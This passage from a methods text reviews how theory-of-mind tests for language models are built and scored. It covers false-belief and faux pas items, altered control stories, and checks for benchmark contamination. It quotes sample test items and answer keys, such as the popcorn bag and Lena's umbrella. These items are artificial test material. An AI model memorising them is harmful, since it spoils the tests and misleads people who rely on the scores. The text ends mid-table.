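A model may answer a published item correctly because it worked out the answer, because it read the item during training, or because it recognised the type of story and supplied the usual ending. Researchers try to tell these explanations apart by changing the item and comparing the answers, and they do this in two main ways.

In the earlier story, Lena leaves her umbrella in the hall cupboard and goes out, and her father then moves it to the car. A writer can keep the logic of this story and replace the content, so that Viktor puts his passport in a drawer and his sister moves it to a suitcase while he is out. A model that has only memorized the text about Lena should do worse on this version. The writer can instead keep Lena's story but change one detail that affects the answer. If her father phones to tell her that the umbrella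 is in the car, she will look there. A model that has learned that people always look where they left things will still answer "the cupboard".

The two designs detect different problems. A model that relies on the script will get Viktor's story right even though the text is new, and a model can get Lena's phone call wrong without having seen the original story. CogToM compared older and newer tasks that differed in both content and procedure, so it could not separate memory for wording from familiarity with a type of story.

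Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The scores are out of date, but the weaknesses found in the items still matter to anyone who writes new items.

### Forty false-belief tasks and their controls

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used 40 tasks written for the study in August 2021, just before the cut-off date for the models' training data. Twenty are about moved objects, and the other 20 are about containers with misleading labels. In one of the container tasks, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes a sentence in which Sam tells a friend what she has found, and the correct answer is "chocolate".

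The first version of the study, from February 2023, had only false-belief stories, so a model could get full marks by always quoting the label. After criticism from reviewers and other researchers, Kosinski revised the items and added three control scenarios to each task in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes it. Each of the four scenarios also has a reversed version with popcorn and chocolate swapped. In each of the resulting eight scenarios, the model answers one question about the real contents and one about Sam's belief, and it gets credit for the task only if all 16 answers are right.

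The table shows how two simple strategies would do on the questions about Sam's belief.

| Scenario | Correct answer | Always quote the label | Always name the real contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Chocolate | Right | Wrong |
| Sam looks inside | Popcorn | Wrong | Right |
| The label is correct | Popcorn | Right | Right |
| A cousin tells Sam | Popcorn | Wrong | Right |

If the developer averaged the answers, a model that always quoted the label would score 50% and one that always named the real contents would score 75%, although neither would be considering what Sam knows. If all the answers had to be right, both models would score zero.

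Under this scoring, even a model that is right 90% of the time on each scenario, with independent errors, would pass only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the tasks. If its errors were concentrated in a few difficult stories, it would pass more. This pass rate therefore can't be compared directly with accuracy on single questions. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in June 2023. Kosinski compares this result with the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies, but notes that researchers usually score people less strictly.

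The controls lowered scores most for davinci-003, an older model and a version of GPT-3. It solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after the wording was revised, and 20% when the scoring also included the controls. GPT-4 started at a similar 95% but fell only to 75%.

Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time and measured how its prediction changed. After the opening sentence, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would report popcorn. The prediction began to shift towards chocolate when the story mentioned the false label, and shifted fully once the story made clear that Sam does not look inside. Item writers could use this procedure to look for unintended clues, because a model that settles on the correct answer before the story has supplied the necessary facts is relying on something else.

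The controls rule out the two strategies in the table, but a model could still pass by using a more complicated pattern. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend also testing for associative learning, as researchers do in animal studies.

### Small alterations to two stories

Ullman (2023) responded to the first version of the study with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which alters two of the study's stories. One is about Sam's popcorn. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. The table lists the eight alterations and the probability that davinci-003 assigned to the original answer, which is "chocolate" in the popcorn story and the place where John left the cat in the other.

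| Alteration | Probability of the original answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John about moving the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

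Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine correctly multiplies a hundred pairs of small numbers but cannot multiply 213 by 261, nobody should give it 99% for multiplication, because it has evidently not learned the general method. Kosinski replies that eight examples based on two of the 40 tasks can't show how often a model fails. Clear failures are strong evidence against a model having a general rule, as Ullman argues, but estimating how well it handles ordinary stories requires a larger sample.

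Either way, a failure counts only if it comes from poor reasoning about beliefs, and with some of these alterations it may not. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to believe that it contains either popcorn or chocolate. Ullman claims only that she should not conclude it is chocolate, but the model has to complete a sentence that states a definite belief. To use this alteration in a scored item, a writer would need to add an option such as "She doesn't know."

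The wording of the question also affected the results. When the bag was transparent, davinci-003 wrongly said that Sam believed it contained chocolate. But when it completed a sentence about what Sam was delighted to have found and loved eating, it favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported the wrong answer for both sentences, but later found that an extra space in the prompt had changed the model's preferred answer. A developer who tests one wording once could easily mistake such an accident for a finding about social reasoning.

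The transparent bag has caused the most debate. Kosinski suggests that davinci-003 may simply not understand transparency, and compares this with children who fail an intelligence-test item because they have never heard of a regatta. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, examined this by changing the story a little at a time. They conclude that models often fail because they do not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, spelling out such implications removes many errors.

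Whether this excuses the models' answers depends on how the developer defines the construct. Knowing that people can see through clear plastic is physical knowledge, but the step from seeing something to knowing about it belongs to theory of mind on the ATOMS map, which has separate categories for percepts and knowledge. If the story adds that Sam recognises the popcorn, hardly anything is left to infer. To test the step from seeing to knowing, a writer could state that the contents are clearly visible through the plastic and leave the respondent to work out what Sam believes.

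### Stress tests on a larger set

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied the same alterations to every suitable original task. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended cues.) One author wrote each version and another checked it. The resulting set has 183 questions.

GPT-4 answered 97.5% of questions correctly on the original stories about moved objects, and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. It answered 68.8% correctly when the question was about the person who had moved the object, and none correctly when the containers were transparent or the objects were placed on them.

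An older version of GPT-3 did better than GPT-4 on three of these alterations, scoring 93.8% on the question about the other person, 71.4% on objects placed on containers and 66.7% on transparent containers. This may not reflect better understanding, because the correct answer to all three is the object's current location. A model that always names that location would get them right and fail every original item. Models can therefore use shortcuts to pass altered items alone, just as they can with original items.

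Shapira and colleagues therefore recommend pairing an easy question with a difficult one and giving credit only if both answers are right. Where pairing is impractical, they suggest reporting separate scores for different parts of the dataset and judging its difficulty by the lowest score. An average over the altered and unaltered items would have hidden that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on one kind of item and got every item of another kind wrong.

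They offer two explanations for the errors. People usually write about surprising events, so training data contains fewer stories in which someone simply sees what is in a transparent bag. Training to be helpful may also lead a model to treat every detail in a question as relevant. If a story mentions a misleading label, a cooperative reader expects the label to mislead somebody. A person could make the same assumption, so making a central detail irrelevant also tests how readily the respondent suspects a trick. Writers can reduce this problem by also including a few irrelevant details in the unaltered stories.

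Shapira and colleagues also rewrote 30 ToMi stories in the same sentence-completion format as the original tasks. GPT-4 scored 87% on the original tasks and, with second-order questions excluded, 52% on the ToMi stories. They take this gap as a sign that models recognise the Sally–Anne pattern, because ToMi also includes stories in which nobody is mistaken. But most people reject some of ToMi's answer keys, such as the one for the story in which Oliver moves the apple to the pantry, so faulty items may account for part of the gap.

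### Newer models and newly written alterations

Ullman worried that models would learn the published alterations. To avoid this problem, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories for seven of the eight alterations, with two questions for each. They tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1, which newer models have since replaced.

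These models handled five of the alterations well. Claude got full marks on the ten questions about them, compared with 7 out of 10 when the researchers switched its reasoning off. For the other two alterations, transparent containers and objects placed on containers, every score was zero except GPT-5's half marks for the transparent containers. In one of these items, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it while Adu is at school. According to its reasoning summary, Claude identified the story as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

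de Haan and colleagues argue that these two alterations are obvious only to someone who can picture the room. The question may also be part of the problem. "Where will Adu look?" could refer to the place he heads for as he comes home or to where his eyes go once he is in the room. Asking where Adu thinks the flower is after he has looked around would remove that ambiguity. With one story per alteration, it is also hard to tell a weakness of the models from a weakness of the story.

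Some of the new items show how adaptation can introduce errors. In one, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, closes it and writes a "nike shoes" label, but the story then says that he can't see inside "the bag", which is probably left over from the story about Sam. In another, R1 repeatedly switched between treating Jake's delight at finding the box as a fact in the story and as the statement it had to judge. de Haan and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate the question from the story, but a clear break between the two might have prevented it.

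### Published and new items side by side

Strachan and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of old and new content. They wrote new items for four published tests and gave them to two GPT models, to LLaMA2 (an open-weight model from Meta) and to people.

| Test | Published items | New items | Change to the scoring | Results on new items compared with published ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
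| False belief | 4 | 3 | – | Near-perfect on both for people and models |
| Hinting | 10 | 6 | No second hint; answers right or wrong | Better for people and LLaMA2; no significant difference for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 |
| Faux pas | 10 | 5 | Only the last of the four questions counts | Better for people; worse for GPT-3.5; no significant difference for GPT-4 or LLaMA2 |
| Strange stories | 8 | 4 | Graded scale of 0 to 2 kept, then converted to a proportion | No significant difference for people or models |

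A fifth test, on irony, used 12 items from an eye-tracking study. The items were not publicly available, so the researchers saw no need to write new ones. They marked irony answers as right or wrong. When a model gave a contradictory reply, such as "yes" followed by an explanation that meant "no", they scored the explanation. Each model took each test 15 times in separate chats, and about 50 people took each test once.

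If models had succeeded by remembering the published wording, their scores should have dropped on the new items. Only GPT-3.5's score on the faux pas test dropped significantly. Strachan and colleagues doubt that familiarity with the published stories explains this drop, because GPT-3.5 had scored close to zero on all but one of them.

The results count against the idea that models were mainly repeating memorised answers, but they can't rule out a smaller effect of memory, partly because of the order of the items. The new items always came last in the same chat, after all the published ones, so the model could use the earlier messages when answering them. Strachan and colleagues found an order effect in their irony test, where GPT-3.5 made more errors on earlier items than on later ones. Such practice could have raised scores on the new items and hidden a drop.

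The new items were also not matched in difficulty to the published ones. People found the new hinting and faux pas stories easier, so a model that did not rely on memory of the published items should probably have scored higher on the new ones. For example, if people average 80% on the published items and 88% on the new ones, while a model scores 88% on both, the model loses its eight-point lead over people even though its score has not fallen. The same pattern would appear if memory had helped the model with the published items. A developer should therefore compare the change in a model's score with the change in people's scores.

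The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that models score equally well on old and new items. Strachan and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that the scores differ and that they do not. A value near 1 favours neither, and researchers commonly require a value below one third to count as moderate evidence of no difference. For the models without a significant difference, the values range from 0.43 to 1.46. Repeating each test 15 times did not make up for the small number of new stories, because every run used the same four to six. With five stories, a single unusually easy one can change the average by up to 20 percentage points.

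Strachan and colleagues consider the new items a convincing control for the hinting task and the strange stories, where the answers are open-ended and the plots vary. They consider this control weak for the false-belief and faux pas tests because the items in those tests have a regular structure, so those tests need items with a changed feature.

### How LLaMA2 passed the faux pas test

The correct answer to every faux pas item was that the speaker did not know. LLaMA2 gave this answer to every item in all but one of its 15 runs and so outscored people, although it had the lowest scores of the three models on the irony, hinting and strange-stories tests. GPT-4 scored well below people, mostly because it replied that the story did not provide enough information. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every item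 right.

But the correct answer was still always the same, so they wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael was an awkward schoolboy who wrote poetry, and at a reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. In the faux pas version, Amanda tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he won't be there. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the third version, she asks him whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she recognises him.

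People and both GPT models answered "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral ending, and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge. LLaMA2's answers did not differ significantly between the neutral ending and the one that implied knowledge. The table shows how often each group answered, on another question, that someone in the story had said something they should not have.

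| Respondents | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.6% | 19.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15.5% | 27.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71.1% | 87.8% |
| LLaMA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LLaMA2 identified something objectionable even in a question about the bar. Its high score on the original test was evidently due in large part to the correct answer always being the same. GPT-4's low score came largely from its tendency not to commit to an answer, so the original test had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

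Three in ten people objected to a remark in the versions that implied knowledge, perhaps because a question about Michael's poetry could embarrass him. If a developer had assumed that these stories contain nothing offensive, that part of the answer key would have been doubtful. The neutral version is meant to show which way a respondent leans when the story gives no evidence of what Amanda knew. It has no correct answer to that question, and GPT-4 answered that it could not tell in 42 of 90 cases.

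Changing a single detail is often enough to turn a story into a control. Shapira and colleagues describe a guest who tells her hosts that she likes all cakes except apple pie, not knowing that they have made one. If the hosts have made a cheesecake instead, the same remark is harmless. They tested models on 22 faux pas stories and 22 equivalent controls. GPT-4 scored 27%, less than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

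### People also fail altered items

Researchers who experiment with altered false-belief stories usually assume that people would find them easy. Strachan and colleagues tested this assumption by giving such stories to 757 people, who each answered one item. The GPT models did poorly, as in earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the alterations.

The researchers suggest that both people and models may have followed the familiar script or overlooked physical facts such as transparency. The wording could also have misled them. Ullman's story with the transparent containers still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. That is true, since he didn't see Mark move the cat, but a reader may take it to mean that John is wrong about where the cat is now.

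This finding makes GPT-4's scores of zero in the tests by Shapira and colleagues harder to interpret. When many people also give the supposedly wrong answer, a model's failure is poor evidence that it lacks an ability that people have. Failures are informative when they occur on altered items that people handle well. The human results do not show that the models have the ability either, because a model and a person can give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

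### When a question contains the word "thinks"

In March 2026, Kouwenhoven and colleagues published results on a set of false-belief items that varies the wording of the question as well as the story. The set, which Trott and colleagues had created in 2023, has 12 scenarios. In one of them, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and his bag in the study, and Seana moves the keys to the study. Four features of each scenario vary:

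| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| What Ed knows | He watches Seana move the keys | He does not see her move them |
| Sentence to complete | Ed thinks the keys are in the … | Ed goes to get the keys from the … |
| First mention of the two places | Hall, then study | Study, then hall |
| Last mention of the two places | Hall, then study | Study, then hall |

Combining these features in every possible way gives 16 versions of each scenario, or 192 items. The correct answer is the hall in half of the items and the study in the other half. The order of the places is also balanced, so preferring the place mentioned first or last doesn't raise a model's score. The researchers compared the probabilities that 17 open-weight models assigned to the two places and counted the more likely place as each model's answer.

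Overall, the word "thinks" improved performance on false-belief items and worsened it on true-belief items. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of its main training phase, before any training to follow instructions. Sizes are given in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model size | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" |
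|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 56.2 | 4.2 | 68.8 | 100 |
| 13 billion | 93.8 | 54.2 | 18.8 | 89.6 |
| 32 billion | 97.9 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 75.0 |

A developer who tested the 13-billion-parameter model only on false-belief items with "thinks" would report 94% accuracy, while one who tested it only on true-belief items with the same word would report 19%. Guessing between the two places would give 50%.

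Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the effect to how people use the verb "thinks". A speaker who knows that the keys are in the study would normally say that Ed knows they are there. Saying "Ed thinks they are in the study" implies that he may be wrong, so the verb makes the model more likely to choose the place where the keys are not. Later work by Trott and colleagues suggests that the verb influences people in a similar way.

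To test whether the verb causes the effect, the researchers recorded one model's internal activity on pairs of items that differed only in the wording of the final sentence. They subtracted one pattern of activity from the other to get a direction that corresponds to the presence of "thinks", then added this direction while the model was processing items without the word. The model's accuracy rose on false-belief items and fell on true-belief ones, as if the word had been there. The researchers calculated the direction without the scenario they were testing, so it could not have carried information about that story.

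The other wording may also be biased. If Ed goes to get the keys from the hall, a reader would naturally assume that the keys are there, since he could not get them from the hall otherwise. This would pull respondents towards the real location and make false-belief items harder. "Ed goes to look for the keys in the …" would not suggest that he finds them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions are based on only two verbs.

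The OLMo 2 results are unlikely to come from memorised wording, because the researchers searched the public training data and did not find the scenarios. However, the stories follow the Sally–Anne format, and larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. This could happen if the larger models had learned the usual ending more thoroughly.

The difference between the two wordings was even larger in models trained to reason. This seems to conflict with de Haan and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes models more robust. Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word, which gives a model no chance to reason in writing, while de Haan and colleagues let the models reason before answering.

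### Rules for writing a balanced set

These experiments support writing items in small sets instead of one at a time. In the umbrella story, Lena can either be out when her father moves the umbrella or watch him move it, and the question can be about what she thinks or what she will do. The table shows how three shortcuts perform on the four combinations.

| Version and question | Correct answer | Where she left it | Where it is now | Where she left it if the question says "think", otherwise where it is now |
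|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena is out; where does she think it is? | Cupboard | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Lena is out; where will she look first? | Cupboard | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Lena watches; where does she think it is? | Car | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Lena watches; where will she look first? | Car | Wrong | Right | Right |

Each shortcut gets exactly half of the answers right, so none can produce a high average, and none can earn credit if the developer requires all four answers to be right. A respondent who guesses between the two places would get all four right one time in 16. Repeating the set with the umbrella moved from the car to the cupboard would reduce this to one in 256 and also reveal a preference for one of the places.

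Strict scoring makes a test look harder than its individual questions are, so the developer should publish the results for each version alongside the share of complete sets. A model that fails only the versions in which Lena is watching has a different problem from one that fails whenever the question contains the word "think", but the combined score would be zero for both. The developer should also report human scores both ways. If each person answered only one version, the developer can compare people with models on single versions but not on complete sets.

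When altering a story, the writer should change the intended feature and then reread all the other sentences. If Lena watches her father from the window, the writer must delete a sentence saying that she "has no idea what happened at home". The changed story must also support one particular answer, which the story about Sam's inability to read does not. If the change depends on a physical fact, such as being able to see through glass, the writer can add a separate question about that fact. Someone who doesn't realise that the contents are visible will then fail that question too.

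New stories are still useful for checking whether a model remembers the wording of old ones, but each test needs more than four to six of them. Old and new stories should appear in random order, and preferably in separate chats, as Strachan and colleagues did with their three endings. The new stories also need their own matched variants, because a model can apply a familiar script to Viktor's passport as easily as to Lena's umbrella.

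Finally, the writer should test every version on people who have not seen the answer key. Each person should see only one version of a story, so that they can't compare versions and work out what the writer changed. If most of the people who see a version reject its keyed answer, the writer has to revise or replace that version or remove the whole set, because dropping one version would leave the set unbalanced.

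## Checks for memorised test material and ways to prevent it

In the experiments with rewritten items, researchers infer memorisation from a model's answers. They can also check for it more directly, by asking the model about a test or by searching its training text. A published test consists of more than its wording, so what they should look for depends on which parts leaked. The example in the table is the strange story in which Ida tells her grandfather that the jumper he gave her fits perfectly.

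| What leaks | Example | What a model could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The story about Ida and the jumper | Recognise the story, without necessarily knowing the answer |
| Key | "She didn't want to hurt his feelings" | Repeat the answer without following the story |
| Scoring rule | Complete explanations earn 2 points, partial ones 1 | Phrase its answers in the way that earns most |
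| Structure | Someone praises an unwelcome present to be kind | Answer any new story of the same type |
| Discussion | An article that explains why Ida lied | Learn the answer even if the developer removed the test itself from the training text |

A leaked answer key is plainly contamination, but familiarity with an item's structure is close to ordinary knowledge. A model that has read many accounts of white lies has learned something about white lies, which is what the test is meant to measure. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets the model score well by some means other than the ability the developer claims to measure.

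### Asking a model to reproduce a test

The simplest check is to give a model the name of a test, or the first half of an item, and compare its continuation with the original. The comparison should focus on details that can't be predicted from the prompt. Given "Lena leaves her umbrella in the hall cupboard and goes out. While she is away, her father", almost any model will have the father move the umbrella. If the model adds that he moves it to the car, as in the original, that is stronger evidence of memorisation, since he could have put it anywhere. The researcher should also run the check on unpublished stories to see how often a model guesses such details correctly.

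To support their decision to write ToMBench from scratch, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of the Sally–Anne test and its answer. Both models produced a story in which Sally leaves a marble in her basket and Anne moves it to a box, and both gave the right answer. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models may have memorised the older tests from their training data.

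The check shows that both models could reproduce the characters, the plot and the answer key. It is weaker evidence that they had memorised the wording, because in GPT-4's version Sally goes out for a walk, which the original does not mention. The Sally–Anne test is probably the most famous item in the field, and a psychology student could reproduce it just as well. Chen and colleagues report no such check for a less famous test, such as the hinting task, so their result can't support a general conclusion about older tests.

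*GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether models already know the classic pictures used in projective tests. In these tests, a person describes an ambiguous picture or tells a story about it, and an examiner interprets the answer. There is no correct answer, but the literature describes the usual interpretations of each picture. Wang and colleagues wanted to give such tests to models that play characters, so they first wrote three groups of questions to check for this knowledge.

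| Questions | Strong sign of memory | Little sign of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Have you seen this picture? Which card is it? | The model names the test or the card | The model only describes the picture |
| What is the story behind it? | The story closely matches the classic interpretation | The story has no clear connection to it |
| When did someone make it, and what does it assess? | The model gives facts that are not visible in the picture | The model guesses from the picture's style |

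The reported result is for one picture from the Thematic Apperception Test and one model, Google's Gemini, which showed strong signs of memorisation on all three groups. In the published reply, Gemini identifies the picture as card 12F, a number that is hard to guess from the picture, and lists common themes such as ageing and conflict between generations.

But the reply also names GenPT and spells out the abbreviation, so Gemini had some information about the researchers' project, perhaps from earlier conversations on the same account. This could have helped it guess which test the picture came from, though probably not which card. A better check would use a new account and include some newly made pictures, to see whether Gemini also "recognises" those.

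### Five measures of how well models know a questionnaire

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of four self-report inventories: the Big Five Inventory, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. These questionnaires have no correct answers, so a model can't get more answers right by memorising them. The concern is that a model may reproduce a profile from the scientific literature instead of showing its own tendencies.

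The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They ran each of five tasks three times. The last column of the table shows the result expected without any special knowledge of the inventory.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Expected without knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an item, given the inventory's name and the item's number | Similarity 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
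| Fill in the item's most informative word | 39% correct | 79% | No agreed value |
| Name the dimension that an item measures | Score 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 with five dimensions |
| Give the score that each answer option earns | Error 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 on a five-point scale |
| Choose the option that produces a given score | Error 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 on a five-point scale |

For the first task, a program turned both sentences into lists of numbers representing their meaning and compared the lists, with 1 as a perfect match. The score for naming dimensions penalises both missed items and wrong assignments, and 1 is again perfect. Errors are average distances in points, so a lower error indicates more memorisation.

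The scoring task is hard to do by simple counting, because some items count in reverse. Someone who strongly agrees with "I see myself as someone who is reserved" gets 1 point for extraversion, not 5. On a five-point scale, a model that guesses at random produces 25 equally likely combinations of true score and guess. The two match in five of these, differ by one point in eight, by two in six, by three in four and by four in two. The expected error is therefore

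(8 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 25 = 40 / 25 = 1.60

For a scale with K points, the general formula is (K² − 1) / (3K), which gives 24/15 = 1.60 for five points and 35/18 ≈ 1.94 for six. Most models had much lower errors, but the largest Llama model had a higher average error of 2.29. Its error on the five-point Big Five Inventory was 2.25, close to the 2.40 that would result from scoring every item backwards, so it may have reversed the scale.

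### How much of this is memory

Han and colleagues conclude that popular inventories show strong contamination, but their own baseline for the first task complicates that conclusion. For the baseline, they compared each item with a short definition of the trait it measures and found an average similarity of 0.32. The average model's reconstructions scored 0.31, so they were no closer to the real items than the definitions were. Models scored slightly above the baseline on the Big Five Inventory (0.36 against 0.32) and the Short Dark Triad (0.24 against 0.19), and below it on the other two inventories.

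GPT-5 had evidently memorised much of the wording of the Big Five Inventory. Its similarity was 0.67, and another language model rated its reconstructions 5.74 on average, on a scale where 6 means highly similar to the original. Most of the other models showed little sign of memorisation, and 17 of the 21 had average ratings of about 2 or lower.

Refusals make some of the other figures unreliable. The researchers left out refused answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97% of requests about the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so its similarity of 0.95, the highest in the study, is based on three answers out of 96 attempts. A refusal also does not show that a model lacks the text, since it may decline for other reasons, such as copyright.

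Asking for items by number can also miss memorisation, because a model may have memorised the sentences but not their order. GPT-5's reconstructions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire scored 0.31, about the same as a definition would. But when given the items with one word missing, GPT-5 supplied the right word for 81% of them.

The missing-word task has the opposite weakness, because the rest of the sentence may reveal the missing word. In an invented portrait such as "It matters to her to be [blank]. She wants to own expensive things", "rich" is an easy guess. Han and colleagues had no model known to be free of contamination, so they used the 10th percentile of their own results as a rough baseline. This baseline was 41% for the Portrait Values Questionnaire, whose portraits contain a lot of context, and only 16% for the Big Five Inventory. A sentence like "I see myself as someone who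 is [blank]" gives almost no clue to the word, so GPT-5's 84% on the Big Five Inventory is hard to explain without memorisation.

Success on the other three tasks may require only comprehension. Anyone who knows what extraversion is can match "is talkative" to it without having seen the questionnaire. The results fit this explanation, since Llama 3.1 70B had a similarity of only 0.10 on the reconstruction task but scored 0.91 for naming dimensions. A researcher could check this by adding newly written statements, such as "I stay until the last guests leave". If models classify these just as well, memory of the inventory contributes little to their success.

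Models can also hit a target score without recalling much of a questionnaire's wording. Qwen3-14B chose the right options on the Big Five Inventory almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.03, although it recovered only 21% of the keywords. Similarly, a job applicant who has never seen a personality test can work out which answers look conscientious. This ability is still a problem for anyone who uses the questionnaires, and rewording the items won't remove it. But Han and colleagues told the models which score to aim for, so their results don't show whether models adjust their answers when nobody asks them to.

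### Searching the training text

If a developer has published a model's training text, researchers can search it for the test items, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did with OLMo 2. Researchers usually look for long runs of identical words. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, treats an item as suspicious if eight-word sequences that also occur in the training text cover more than 80% of the item.

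This method misses reworded test items. For example, "Lena puts her umbrella in the cupboard in the hall, then leaves" shares no run of eight words with the original sentence about Lena. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, therefore compared texts by meaning. They searched all the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and a random 1% of its much larger body of general text. A program converted each passage and test item into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers selected the passages most similar to each item. A language model then judged whether each selected passage duplicated the item. The researchers checked 190 of these judgements by hand and found that the model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs.

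The researchers found reworded duplicates for every item in one programming test and for 76% of the items in another. They found none for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. This result is better evidence than a search for identical words would provide, but they did not search 99% of the general text.

Spiesberger and colleagues count a passage as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the passage is enough to solve the item. Under that definition, the story about Viktor's passport is a duplicate of the story about Lena's umbrella, and both are duplicates of the Sally–Anne test. One well-explained false-belief story in a training text could therefore contaminate many items that nobody has written yet.

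Outsiders can't search the training text of most commercial models, but they can apply statistical tests that use a model's word probabilities to estimate whether a passage was in that text. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that such tests perform close to chance when the passages used in training and those left out are otherwise comparable. It also cites a method based on a model's internal activity, which scored 54 for passages that occurred once in training and 52 for those that occurred twice, on a scale where 50 is chance.

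Finding an item in the training text doesn't prove that it raised the score. In controlled experiments, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) put test questions into the training text four times each. Their effect on scores shrank as training continued.

### Comparing items from before and after training

Another check compares a model's scores on items published before and after its training data ended. The model can't have memorised the later items, so a much higher score on the earlier ones suggests that it remembers them. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes how GPT-4 solved all ten programming problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

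The method assumes that the old and new items are equally hard. This is difficult to achieve when the new items are written later, as Strachan and colleagues' new stories showed. *Excess Separability* recommends planning for the comparison when the test is written. The developer finishes all the items, picks some at random to hold back, and publishes the rest. Because the choice is random, the two sets differ in difficulty only by chance, and a gap between later models' scores on the two sets suggests exposure to the published items.

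The sets have to be fairly large. If each has 100 items and a model scores around 80%, chance alone will often produce gaps of up to about 11 percentage points. With 500 items in each, those gaps shrink to about 5 points. NICE has only 137 items in all, so this method could detect only very strong memorisation of it.

### Why new wording does not hide an old structure

Comparing published and held-back items can also miss contamination completely. Spiesberger and colleagues split 250 MuSR items into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on copies of one half, with worked answers. In one version they used exact copies, and in another, newly generated stories with the same underlying logic. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a separate set of detective stories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

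| Training material | Half used for training | Other half | Separate detective stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Regenerated stories | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |

Scores rose by about 20 points on items that the model had never seen in any form. A developer who had published one half of the items and kept the other secret would have found a gap of less than one point between the two halves, and might have concluded that contamination had not affected the scores. The regenerated stories raised scores as much as the exact copies did, so memorised wording explains hardly any of the improvement.

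The model may have become better at reasoning about such stories, or it may have learned how MuSR items work. The flat results on the separate detective stories suggest the second explanation, but only weakly, because those stories may have been too hard for Olmo 3 to show any progress. It scored 28% on them, and guessing would give about 24%.

To test whether a more realistic amount of exposure would matter, the researchers mixed 500 reworded MuSR stories into 9,500 ordinary training examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than versions trained without the stories. For Olmo 3, part of this difference came from the comparison version getting worse during training. The researchers had found no MuSR duplicates to count, so they based the amount on how often duplicates of a programming test occur. The result shows that a few hundred similar stories can raise scores,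 but not that real training data contain that many.

The effect of training on reworded test items varies between tests. Training on reworded puzzles from one half of a logic test did not raise scores on the other half, and one way of rewording them lowered scores. Training on reworded programming problems raised scores on a related programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like useful learning than contamination. False-belief stories are probably closer to MuSR than to the logic puzzles, because they reuse the same plot with different names, but Spiesberger and colleagues did not test them.

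### What each defence protects against and what it costs

| Defence | Protects against | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
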